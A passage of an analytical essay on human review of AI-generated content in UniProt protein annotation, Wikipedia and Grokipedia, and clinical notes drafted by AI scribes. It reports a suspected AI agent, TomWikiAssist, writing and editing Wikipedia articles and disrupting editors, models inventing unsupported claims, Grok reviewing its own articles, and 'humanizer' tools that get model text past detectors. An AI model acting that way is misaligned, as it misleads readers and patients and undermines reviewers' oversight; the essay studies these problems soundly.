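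By release 2024_04, ProtNLM had named more than 28 million proteins, about 11% of the database at the time. Bateman and colleagues call its predictions accurate, but their overview doesn't give an error rate, a confidence threshold for accepting a name, or the number of names curators checked. Even a 2% error rate would mean 560,000 wrong names, nearly as many as there are entries in Swiss-Prot.

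The names are also hard to review. A curator can see from the evidence tag that a model produced the name, but has no paper to open and no family rule to inspect. Replacing "Uncharacterized protein", which was at least true, with a specific name risks overprediction, the most common error in the 2009 study.

Bateman and colleagues report how some other models performed in two competitions. In the first, which was public, UniProt asked teams to predict where proteins bind metals. About 17% of curated proteins have this annotation, but only 3% of unreviewed ones do. Every team's predictions contained many false positives. The second competition, to predict protein functions, used training and test data that curators had helped prepare. It went better, and UniProt may adopt some of the winning code. In both cases, UniProt could test software against the reviewed entries. This use of human review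 doesn't depend on reading the software's output entry by entry.

### Drafts for curators, and a smaller database

Language models may soon change curators' work. Curators already use machine learning to find relevant papers. In 2024 UniProt was running pilot projects in which a large language model summarises papers, both to fill out unreviewed entries and to help curators cover more of the literature. Another idea was to send a model's draft annotations to a paper's authors, whose knowledge of their own experiments should help them spot false statements. Researchers already submit annotations through a web form, and a curator reviews each one, but UniProt had received only 3,967 submissions by release 2024_04. Bateman and colleagues give no results from the pilots. If the drafts work well, curators will spend less time writing and more time approving, and automation bias will become a bigger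 risk.

The largest recent change in the share of reviewed entries came from removing unreviewed ones. UniProt (2025) announced that it would limit the unreviewed part mainly to reference proteomes, the full sets of proteins from organisms chosen to represent their relatives. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted about 200 million entries in UniProtKB on 20 January 2026, of which 59 million were due for removal, leaving 141 million. This raises the reviewed share from about 0.3% to 0.4% without any additional review. The error rate may not fall, because UniProt selected entries for removal mainly because they were redundant or unrepresentative, not because their annotations were wrong.

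The sequences remain in an archive, but without the detailed annotations. The losses are uneven, and only 12.5% of the virus entries that Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder counted, including those already archived, will stay in the main database. One entry marked for removal describes BCR-ABL1, a fused protein that drives a form of leukaemia and is the target of drugs for that disease. It was listed because it does not belong to a reference proteome.

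## Wikipedia and Grokipedia: encyclopedia text checked by people and by a model

Unlike UniProt, Wikipedia doesn't separate reviewed text from unreviewed text. Anyone can add text to most of its articles, readers see the text at once, and volunteers check as much of it as they have time for. Their main test is verifiability, which means a statement should cite a published source that contains it. Editors can remove a claim that lacks such a source even if the claim is true.

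Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, uses a language model called Grok instead of volunteer editors. Grok writes the articles and decides whether to accept corrections that readers suggest.

### An audit of 178 student articles

Wiki Education, a non-profit organisation, helps university students write for Wikipedia as coursework. Its programmes bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2025, its staff saw more and more text formatted the way chatbots often do, with bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can easily fix formatting, so the staff mainly wanted to know whether the text was accurate.

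Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) describes the audit that followed. Sage Ross, the organisation's chief technology officer, ran the 3,078 new articles its programmes had produced since 2022 through Pangram, a tool that estimates whether a model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, or 5.8%, all from after the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month of the summer checking those 178 articles.

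Only 7% of the articles, about 12, had invented sources, fewer than expected. More than two-thirds, at least 119, failed verification because they made plausible claims that the real, relevant sources they cited did not support.

Counting the articles that have at least one unsupported sentence can make a small problem look large. If an article has 20 cited sentences and each has a 5% chance of being unsupported, the article has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of being counted. But in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

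Staff moved recent work back to sandboxes, the pages where editors draft text. They cut some older articles down to a few lines and proposed others for deletion, though volunteers removed several of the deletion notices. Wiki Education estimated that the clean-up took far more time than the participants had spent writing.

### Why a quick read missed the errors

Most of the edits that staff had to revert looked acceptable at first glance. Suppose an article says that a lighthouse was automated in 1987 and cites a history of that coast's lighthouses. The date is believable, the book exists, and it has a chapter on this lighthouse. A reviewer can confirm all of this without learning that the chapter never mentions automation, and readers won't notice unless they open the book. In its earlier spot checks, Wiki Education had mostly checked whether the cited sources were real, so this sentence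 would have passed.

Checking the claim properly is slow. The reviewer can stop once they find the date in the book, but if it isn't there, they have to read the whole chapter to be sure, and perhaps search the rest of the book. Then someone has to find another source or delete the sentence. A person who writes from the book already has the right page open, and a doctor who corrects a drafted note remembers the visit. Wiki Education concluded that its staff would need far more time to verify a model-written article than to research and write one themselves. It didn't time the two tasks, but when nearly every sentence fails, the reviewer does all the work of research and can keep almost none of the text.

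Students also write too much for Wiki Education to check all of it. *Reflecting on the Fall 2025 term for the Wikipedia Student Program* (Wiki Education, 2026) reports that 6,410 students enrolled that term and added 49,500 references. Spending five minutes on each reference would take more than 4,100 hours, or over two years of full-time work for one person. Wiki Education therefore has to choose what to check, and it uses Pangram to do so.

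### The articles nobody checked

Staff verified only the articles that a detector flagged, so the audit can't show how much worse these were than articles that students wrote without a chatbot. In a forum thread that ColinWright (2026) started about the post, one commenter objected that unsupported claims have always been common on Wikipedia and asked for the baseline. The audit doesn't have one.

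It also doesn't show how many bad articles remain. Pangram passed 2,900 articles. If one in twenty of them contained an unsupported claim, that would be 145 articles, more than the 119 or so that staff found.

Pangram seems to rarely mistake human writing for AI text. Researchers including Ross ran it on student edits made from 2015 up to the launch of ChatGPT, and it classed all of them as human. This test doesn't measure how much AI text Pangram misses, and Wiki Education admits it has no good way to assess that.

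The text Pangram misses may also differ from the text it flags. A student who rewrites a chatbot's draft and checks every source is probably less likely to set off the detector than one who pastes the draft unchanged. The two-thirds failure rate therefore applies to text that reads like raw chatbot output, and may well overstate the rate for everything written with a model's help. But students can disguise a careless draft with a "humanizer", a program that rewrites model text to get past detectors.

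### Asking the author for the passage

From autumn 2025, Wiki Education checked participants' edits with Pangram almost immediately. When Pangram flagged an edit, the participant received an email and staff received a ticket. Staff reverted any flagged text in live articles. Of the 1,406 alerts in the second half of the year, only 314 (22%) concerned live articles, and most of the rest came from early exercises in sandboxes. Pangram raised false alarms over bibliographies and outlines, which contain little continuous prose, so staff switched off the emails for those exercises.

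Based on earlier trends, Wiki Education had expected about 25% of participants to add model-written text to live articles. In autumn 2025, 5% did.

Participants can get their text back by proving that it is sound. Wiki Education's mid-year update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), explains that staff ask them to confirm every claim and to quote the source paragraph they summarised. This leaves much less work for the reviewer, who can compare one sentence with one paragraph instead of searching a whole book for the lighthouse's date, because the author does the searching. The quoted paragraph works like the "receipt" that Sánchez proposed. In 2025, some instructors had also tried to verify flagged work themselves. Many came to agree with Wiki Education about chatbot text, although in many cases the students swore they had written it.

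The share of student-added text that was flagged peaked in spring 2025 and had fallen to just above 10% by mid-2026. The emails and training probably caused much of the decline, since it began in the term when they started. But participants know that flagged text triggers an email, so some may have learned to disguise chatbot text instead of giving up chatbots. Staff could test this by verifying a random sample of unflagged articles each term, which would also supply the missing baseline.

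### Wikipedia's ban and its two exceptions

English Wikipedia's volunteers dealt with the most careless cases first. In August 2025 they made suspected model-written articles eligible for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion, about a week long. Editors typically use it for articles with obvious signs that nobody read them before publication, such as the leftover phrase "Here is your Wikipedia article on". Editors also look for fabricated references, but only 7% of the articles in Wiki Education's audit contained them.

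A guideline against using models to generate new articles "from scratch", quoted by Willison (2025), appeared in November, but it did not cover additions to existing articles. On 20 March 2026 the volunteers replaced it with a broader rule against generating or rewriting any article content with a language model. Quartz reports the vote as 40 to 2, which is consistent with the "more than 40 editors" in Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026). German Wikipedia had adopted a ban in February by a majority of almost two-thirds, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

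Workload was one reason for the change. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that more and more reports to administrators concerned language models and that "editors were being overwhelmed". In early March, a suspected AI agent called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited others. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the new rule, told Adair that an agent can run all day and disrupt far more than a human editor, even one using a model.

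Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models makes two exceptions, both of which require human review. The first lets editors ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided they review each suggestion and the model adds no content. The guideline warns that a model may go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited source no longer supports the sentence. An editor who has just written the passage from its sources is well placed to notice this.

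The second exception is for translating articles from Wikipedias in other languages. Under Wikipedia's guideline on LLM-assisted translation, translators must know both languages well enough to confirm the translation, and must remove anything the model invented. They must also check the original article's sources and make sure the translation reflects them fairly. This can catch errors that comparing the two texts would miss, such as a French article's misreading of a book. Editors may keep an unchecked translation on a draft page, but must label it as needing review.

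The ban saves reviewers work only where the use of a model is obvious or admitted. In doubtful cases, someone still has to check the sources. Some people naturally write like chatbots, so the guideline requires more than stylistic evidence before editors punish anyone, and advises them to check whether the text complies with Wikipedia's other policies.

Software now helps find suspicious edits. Since December 2025, one filter has logged text that a model may have written, and since September 2026 another has looked for citations that may come from a chatbot. Later that month, English Wikipedia also began warning people who paste text containing metadata from a major chatbot. People who retype the text or remove the metadata will not see the warning.

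It is hard to tell whether these rules have reduced the amount of AI-written text. Researchers at Princeton University estimated that AI wrote about 5% of some 3,000 articles created in August 2024, and repeating the estimate for articles from late 2026 would give a rough answer. Some editors already want more done, and David Lovett, who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that the new rule isn't strict enough.

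### Paid translators and the four-warning rule

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA) is a non-profit that pays people to improve and translate Wikipedia articles, using language models for most of the work. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes how this led to errors. OKA's contractors, many of them in poorer countries, pasted articles into a chatbot and published the output, which they were supposed to review first. According to instructions in one of OKA's spreadsheets, they were to change content only after checking that the model was correct.

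Lebleu checked the first few translations on a list and found errors. Some articles had swapped one source for another or gained sentences with no source. An article on the 1879 French Senate election had new paragraphs that cited unrelated material. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family cited a book page for the family's origins, but that page does not discuss the family. Errors were probably common, since Lebleu did not pick out the worst cases, but a handful of articles is too few to give a reliable rate.

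Anyone comparing the French and English texts would notice an extra paragraph, so in some cases the translators can't have compared them. Wikipedia editors complained that many translators had very poor English or did not read through their work. The translators may also have had little time. An OKA job advertisement offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week. At 20 articles, that leaves at most two hours each for translation, formatting and sources.

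Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, replied that OKA pays by the hour and sets no fixed quota, and that senior editors review samples of the work. He said some of the problem cases involved unusually high output for the time spent, which he saw in retrospect as a warning sign. Articles per hour would be an easy way to choose whose work to check first.

The Wikipedia editors decided not to ban the project. Instead, an OKA translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked if another example is found. Editors may then delete the translator's contributions without checking them individually, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for them.

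How well this works depends on how many articles other editors check. Suppose a translator publishes ten articles a week for six months, and 26 of the 260 (10%) contain an unsupported claim. If other editors check 5% of the articles and catch every error in them, they will find only one or two of the 26, and the translator will keep working. They would need to check nearly a fifth of the articles to find the five failures that lead to a block. If half of the translator's articles are bad, checking 5% will turn up six or seven failures. The rule is therefore good at removing people whose work is mostly unreliable, but it leaves most occasional errors in place.

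OKA now also requires translators to give the finished draft to a second model, which compares it with the original and lists possible discrepancies and omissions. This comparison could well catch a paragraph added in translation, but not an error carried over from the original. Zimmermann called the early results highly effective but gave no figures. He presents the check as a complement to human review, and OKA may add formal peer review if it proves insufficient.

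### An encyclopedia edited by its own author

Musk promised that Grokipedia would be a "massive improvement" on Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. The practical case for it is speed and coverage. Grokipedia opened with 885,279 articles and had about six million by the summer of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk’s AI answer to Wikipedia has quietly stopped updating*. English Wikipedia has just over seven million after 25 years. Spending one hour reviewing each of Grokipedia's six million articles would have taken about 3,500 people a year of full-time work.

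Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly, but they can submit a correction through a form. Grok then approves or rejects it, and ThePrint reports that it used to decide on most submissions within minutes. Grok also suggests changes, and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that its suggestions overtook those from people in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total.

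A fast decision is useful only if it is right, and a model may be bad at recognizing its own errors. NELL's automatic checks failed when two extractors shared a weakness, and on Grokipedia the same model, Grok, is both author and reviewer. If Grok wrote a false sentence because it relied on an unreliable website, it may rely on that website again when it reviews a reader's complaint.

### Where Grokipedia gets its facts

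In *What did Elon change?*, the largest comparison of the two encyclopedias, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 articles from Grokipedia's first week, 99.8% of the total, and matched them by title with Wikipedia's. They split the articles into short passages and used a language model to score how close the passages were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. The 56% of Grokipedia articles with a notice naming Wikipedia as the source scored 0.90 on average. The rest scored 0.77, but some also contained copied text. For example, the page on an Indian power station had no such notice but repeated Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996".

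The comparison of sources used a list in which Wikipedia's editors rate 880 websites they have often discussed. Blacklisted websites are among those the editors trust least.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with a blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
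| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

The last two rows exaggerate the difference somewhat, because Grokipedia's articles are much longer and cite about twice as many sources, so each has more chances to include a bad one. Wikipedia's own list may also favour Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he did this study independently. But a second set of ratings, which combines the judgements of outside experts, gave a similar result, with 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's going to higher-quality sources. Grokipedia also cited the neo-Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, while Wikipedia never cited it.

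A later study, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; revised October 2026), classified sources by type instead of reputation. It covered 1,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia articles and their Grokipedia counterparts, as they stood in September 2026, and sorted nearly 600,000 citations into eight categories. Grokipedia relied less than Wikipedia on academic and journalistic sources, and more on user-generated content and on publications from campaign groups and think tanks.

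Triedman and Mantzarlis had found more academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sources than among Wikipedia's. Grokipedia's sourcing did not necessarily get worse between that count and the later one, because the earlier count covered only the top 100 websites for nearly the whole encyclopedia, while the later one covered every citation in a small set of prominent articles.

### Accuracy and corrections

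Neither study measured how many of Grokipedia's statements are true, or how many of its citations support them. The evidence on accuracy consists mostly of single cases. PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, found that Grokipedia's article on the Canadian singer Feist was a copy of Wikipedia's with one added line. That line said her father died in May 2021 but cited an article from 2017, a mismatch that a careful reader could catch from the dates alone.

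Checking a sentence against its source misses other errors. Renée DiResta, a researcher of online misinformation, writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that her original entry falsely accused her team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The source was a man who had made this accusation. A reviewer who checked only whether the source contained the claim would have approved the sentence, so reviewers also have to judge whether the source is trustworthy.

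Critics went looking for such errors, so the cases don't show how common they are. Grokipedia's rewriting sometimes improved on Wikipedia's text. Triedman and Mantzarlis preferred its article on the Canadian actress Ellen David because it summarised her roles and put them in a table, while Wikipedia listed her films in a long sentence.

Corrections to Grokipedia became less dependable in the spring of 2026. A major rewrite on 14 March changed passages that readers had already corrected, so the site wrongly labelled some accepted corrections as rejected. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, found no change to any article after 24 April. They counted 13,002 unanswered suggestions from readers, according to PPC Land. The form still accepted new suggestions, so people kept reporting errors without knowing that nothing would happen.

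During those months, none of Grokipedia's about six million articles was reviewed. Every outdated statement stayed, and other AI systems could repeat it. The Guardian had reported in January that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 often cited Grokipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers can also fall behind, but they don't all stop reviewing at once.

Grokipedia may have brought Wikipedia more human review. Mehdizadeh and colleagues cite a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies. Those with a Grokipedia counterpart received more edits from people after Grokipedia launched, especially if the two versions differed a lot.

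Grokipedia resumed updating and acting on readers' requests in September 2026. In November, Adair found two Grokipedia entries about himself, one of which credited him with the career of a baseball coach of the same name.

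## Clinical notes drafted by AI scribes and signed by doctors

An AI scribe is software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor then corrects and signs. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025), a commentary on the risks, reports that about 30% of physician practices used one by 2025. A doctor is better placed to check a draft note than a Wikipedia editor is to check an article, because the doctor has just taken part in the conversation the note records.

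### From the visit to the record

Once the patient agrees, the doctor starts a recording on a phone or laptop. The software transcribes it and works out who said what, and a language model condenses the transcript into a draft. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the scribe used at the University of California, Irvine, which can draft four sections of a note: the history of the illness, the physical exam, the results, and the doctor's assessment and plan. Doctors insert the sections they want into the patient's record, edit them and sign. Other doctors will rely on the signed note when they treat the patient. Billing staff will also rely on it, as will lawyers if something goes wrong.

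The doctor can spot errors that nobody else could. In one case at Irvine, a scribe attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. In another, it recorded a discussion of chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come into the room about a different patient. Neither statement would look odd in a medical record. The doctor also knows what the note should contain and so can notice omissions, which most reviewers struggle to find.

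But doctors check the draft against their memory of the visit, which fades. When physicians at another Californian hospital rated their drafts, half did so more than 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter after more than 21 hours. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) describes an Australian trial in which a doctor couldn't say whether a long passage in a draft reflected the visit. "I'm just trusting what it wrote down if I can't recall the whole consultation," the doctor said.

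Later readers have even less to check the note against. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scribe company at Hawaii Pacific Health deletes recordings and transcripts after 30 days. A specialist who reads a year later that the patient takes methadone can ask the patient, but can't check the note against its source. Some scribes link statements in the note to passages in the transcript, but the links help only while the transcript exists.

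Doctors also copy text from old notes into new ones, which can carry errors over. AI scribes may reduce this copying. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, studied 14 American emergency departments and found copied text in 9.4% of notes drafted by a scribe and 18.3% of ordinary notes. They did not check whether either kind was accurate.

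### What 31 physicians found in their drafts

The most detailed error counts come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They looked for four kinds of error:

- an omission, meaning something the physician would have put in the note
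- a hallucination, meaning something the scribe made up
- an accidental inclusion, meaning something said in the visit that the scribe misattributed or should have left out
- bias, meaning wording that might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group

They also rated how much harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

| | Drafts affected | Rated 1–3 | Rated 4–5 |
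|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

About a third of the drafts (32%) had at least one error, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common error, but hallucinations were twice as likely to be serious. One draft included an instruction for the patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. A typical milder error was recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

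If 5.3% of all 7,545 drafts had a serious error, these 31 physicians received about 400 such drafts in two months. The number could easily be 250 or 600, even if the rated drafts were typical. They may not have been, because the physicians had volunteered for the pilot and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

The physicians could also report only the errors they noticed. If they noticed two thirds of the serious ones, 8% of drafts had a serious error, and 2.7% would still have one after the physicians corrected everything they noticed. Taylor and colleagues didn't compare the drafts with transcripts, so it isn't possible to tell from the pilot what share of the errors the physicians noticed.

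*For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition, an older technology. Doctors may catch fewer of a language model's errors, because these usually read well, whereas a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense.

### Why error rates differ between studies

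In the Australian trial, 100 hospital clinicians on the Gold Coast had a scribe for 16 weeks in 2024. Only 43 replied to a survey, of whom 47%, or about 20, said they had seen hallucinations. About four of those said it happened often. The 47% isn't directly comparable with the 11.5% at Davis, which is a share of drafts rather than people.

Even if errors are rare, a clinician who uses a scribe often enough will see one. The average participant used the scribe for four consultations a week, or 64 over the trial. If 1% of drafts contained a hallucination and clinicians noticed every one, 47% of clinicians with 64 drafts would see at least one (1 − 0.99⁶⁴). At the Davis rate, practically all of them would. The Australian scribe may have produced fewer hallucinations, or the clinicians may have noticed fewer or forgotten some by the time of the survey.

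A survey of this kind isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It does help identify what to check, since the hallucinations concerned drug allergies, medications, blood pressure, smoking and living arrangements, among other things. Several staff did not trust the software.

In a more direct check, a senior doctor on the Gold Coast team compared 18 drafts with full transcripts and with the notes clinicians had written themselves for the same visits. The drafts scored 37.1 out of 40 for overall quality, and the clinicians' own notes scored 34.6. The drafts were more thorough but slightly less accurate. The comparison with clinicians' notes is important because doctors leave things out too, but 18 pairs judged by one person can't settle which notes are better.

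Topaz and colleagues put the error rate of modern scribes at about 1–3%, but warn that some studies count only false statements as hallucinations while others include omissions and inconsistencies. At Davis, 45% of the errors were omissions, so excluding them would have nearly halved the count.

The unit matters just as much, and Topaz and colleagues do not say whether their figure refers to words, sentences or notes. As with the student articles on Wikipedia, a small error rate per sentence can mean a large one per document. If 1% of sentences were invented, the scribe company could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, but about 39% of 50-sentence notes would contain at least one invented sentence.

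### An official audit in Ontario

Ontario's government approved 20 AI scribe vendors for healthcare providers to buy from. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the government chose them. The vendors' software processed two simulated visits, and all 20 vendors had some problem with accuracy, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026).

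This result is worse than the Davis pilot would suggest. If 32% of drafts contain an error, about nine of the 20 vendors should have made no errors in either visit. One possible reason for the difference is that testers know exactly what was said in a staged visit, so they find errors that a busy physician would miss. The software was also older. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant quoted by Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), objected that the tests took place several years ago and that newer systems are better. He may well be right, but much of the other evidence on scribes also dates from 2024.

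The auditor, Shelley Spence, also noted that nothing required users to confirm that they had checked a note. She recommended that the software require this confirmation, according to CP24 (2026). The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that doctors still make the final decisions on matters such as prescriptions. But a doctor may base those decisions on an earlier note.

A confirmation step would make it clear who is responsible for a note. It may not help doctors catch many more errors, because they can tick a box without reading the note, just as they can sign it. The "Verify" labels in Skitka's flight simulator didn't help much either.

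### What clinicians change, and why

Guo and colleagues interviewed their 30 clinicians in January and February 2026, showed them examples of edited drafts and asked what was behind the changes. Most of the clinicians had used the scribe in more than 50 visits. The answers fell into four groups:

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who gave it (of 30) |
|---|---|
| To make the note read professionally and quickly | 26 |
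| To add detail that their specialty needs | 25 |
| To meet billing, legal and evidence standards | 25 |
| To correct factual errors | 17 |

Correcting facts was the least common of the four, although the examples shown may have influenced the answers. Many edits concern style. If a doctor asks about black stool, the scribe may write "black stool" where a doctor would use the medical term and write "patient denies melena". Clinicians also found the drafts too long. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, which compares drafts with final text from 200 notes, found that clinicians often shortened, moved or removed details of patients' social circumstances, and suggests that this may reflect a trade-off between completeness and a note that people can read quickly.

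Other edits add information that was unavailable to the scribe. In an example from the Gold Coast, a draft plan for a patient awaiting bowel surgery advised avoiding antibiotics unless absolutely necessary. The doctor kept that line but added that the patient should take amoxicillin, an antibiotic, every day until the operation. Doctors there explained that they don't say everything aloud during a visit, and that they use the patient's older records, which aren't in the scribe's audio.

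Several clinicians at Irvine complained that the scribe turned possible diagnoses into definite ones. A rheumatologist may write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "not lupus", partly as legal protection. If the scribe drops the qualifier, another doctor may stop looking for the disease, or start treating it.

### What an edit rate measures

Scribe software can automatically record how much of a draft the doctor changes, so a hospital could use this edit rate as a rough measure of review. At Davis, the scribe company calculated the rate by dividing the number of words added, deleted or replaced by the length of the final note. Rates for individual notes were available for 960 of the 7,545. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. In Hawaii, doctors reported that 104 of 494 drafts (21.1%)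 needed no editing.

The edit rate was a poor measure of errors in the Davis pilot. The ear, nose and throat specialists found nothing of concern in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words. Family doctors changed only 8%, although their worst draft scored 1.8 out of 4 for quality. Across the pilot, 68% of the rated drafts had no error but only 15% went unedited, so physicians must have edited many error-free drafts.

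A doctor may have left a note unedited because the draft was good or because they hadn't read it. Taylor and colleagues don't report whether any of the 143 unedited notes contained errors. If errors were as common in them as in the rated drafts, about 46 of them contained errors.

Even a count of corrected errors would be ambiguous, because it could fall either when the software improves or when doctors miss more errors. Suppose 10% of drafts are wrong and doctors catch 60% of the errors. They correct 6% of all drafts, and 4% stay wrong. A year later, they correct only 3%. If the software has improved so that 5% of drafts are wrong, and doctors still catch 60% of the errors, 2% stay wrong. But if the software is the same and doctors now catch only 30% of the errors, 7% stay wrong.

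To tell them apart, someone other than the doctor has to check a sample of signed notes against the transcripts before the company deletes the transcripts. Unedited notes would be a good place to start. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking changes in the share of notes that doctors edit heavily or leave unedited, which could at least show a hospital when to look more closely.

Edit rates from different hospitals are not always comparable. The abstract of the Gold Coast study states that clinicians accepted 58% of drafts without modification, but the figure comes from a score of 0.58 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, for 21 pairs of drafts and final notes. The score means roughly that the drafts and final notes shared 58% of their words. It doesn't show how many drafts clinicians accepted unchanged.

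### Does review decline with use?

One of the Gold Coast doctors worried that people would stop checking once they got used to the scribe, saying, "I know that busy doctors don't check things." Research on complacency makes this plausible, but there is little evidence either way. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, looked at six published evaluations of scribes in real practice and found none that tested for automation bias or followed doctors' reasoning over time. Ekstrom calls it an open question how automation bias works when the machine produces an account of a whole visit instead of a single recommendation.

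Long-term studies have mostly tracked how much doctors use scribes. In the American emergency departments, 49% of 414 clinicians were active users about a year after the rollout, and 77% of those used the scribe for more than 40% of their notes. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* reports that the share of outpatient consultations with a scribe rose from 2.7% to about 31% in 16 months. These figures don't show how carefully clinicians read the drafts.

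The data to test whether doctors check AI drafts less carefully over time may already exist. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, had editing data for all those notes, from 1,295 European clinicians. Sorting such data by each clinician's months of use would show whether editing declines. If it does, checking the notes against transcripts could show whether the drafts had improved or the doctors had become less careful.

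### Time saved on notes

AI scribes save doctors some time on notes, even after editing. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, combined the results of 17 studies in which clinicians edited the drafts. The pooled estimate was a reduction in time of 0.72 standard deviations, a unit based on the usual spread between clinicians. A separate estimate from 14 studies, a reduction of 0.71, combines workload with burnout, although it is often quoted as the reduction in workload alone.

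In Hawaii, the standard deviation before the pilot was about 3.5 minutes per appointment, so the pooled estimate of −0.72 standard deviations would mean a saving of 2.5 minutes. Frequent users there logged a saving of only 1.5 minutes, from 7.1 to 5.6. The pooled estimate may overstate the saving. Zhao and colleagues found no randomised controlled trials, rated most of the studies as weak, and saw signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

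Larger comparisons give modest savings:

- Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in EHR Documentation Time* describes a study of five American hospitals over more than two years. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation (10%) and 13 minutes less in the record system overall (3%). They saw one additional patient every two weeks.
- *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* compared scribe users with a control group and found 1.8 minutes less time in notes per appointment, a reduction of 15.9%. Time spent on documentation after hours did not differ.
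- In the emergency departments, clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with a scribe, but the 164 who wrote both kinds of note spent about as long editing one as the other, with medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes.

The last result leaves out the time clinicians spent composing the ordinary notes, so it doesn't mean scribes save no time. It also leaves out any pause of more than a minute without a keystroke or mouse movement, which could include careful reading.

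Doctors tend to feel that AI scribes save them more time than the logs show. Among 79 doctors in Hawaii, the number who reported at least eight hours a week of record work outside clinic hours fell from 25 to 6. The logs of frequent users showed that such work fell by less than four minutes a day, which could have been chance. Large totals can also mislead. Harvey and colleagues cite 15,700 hours saved in a year at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, while Ekstrom gives nearly the same total for ten weeks. Spread over the year's roughly 2.5 million visits, 15,700 hours is 23 seconds a visit.

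None of these studies shows how much of the time saved came from less careful review. Frequent users in Hawaii spent a total of 5.6 minutes per note. Their average note had 6,121 characters, or about 1,000 words, which takes around four minutes to read. They could probably skip some standard text, but they still had little time to reread the rest.

### Drafted messages are a different task

Some hospitals also use language models to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. A Dartmouth College study presented in July 2026 suggests that editing these drafts may take longer than writing a reply from scratch. The study covered only messages, so it doesn't contradict the time savings on notes.

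Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool that compares a model's drafts with the replies clinicians actually write. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), which appears to be the paper itself, describes the comparison as covering both content and themes. The drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and left out questions. For example, when a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea, the model's draft suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. Her physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

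An AI scribe summarises a conversation in which the doctor has already asked the questions. A drafted reply has to include some of the doctor's thinking, and if that thinking is wrong, correcting a few words won't help. Replies are also short, so writing one from scratch doesn't take long.

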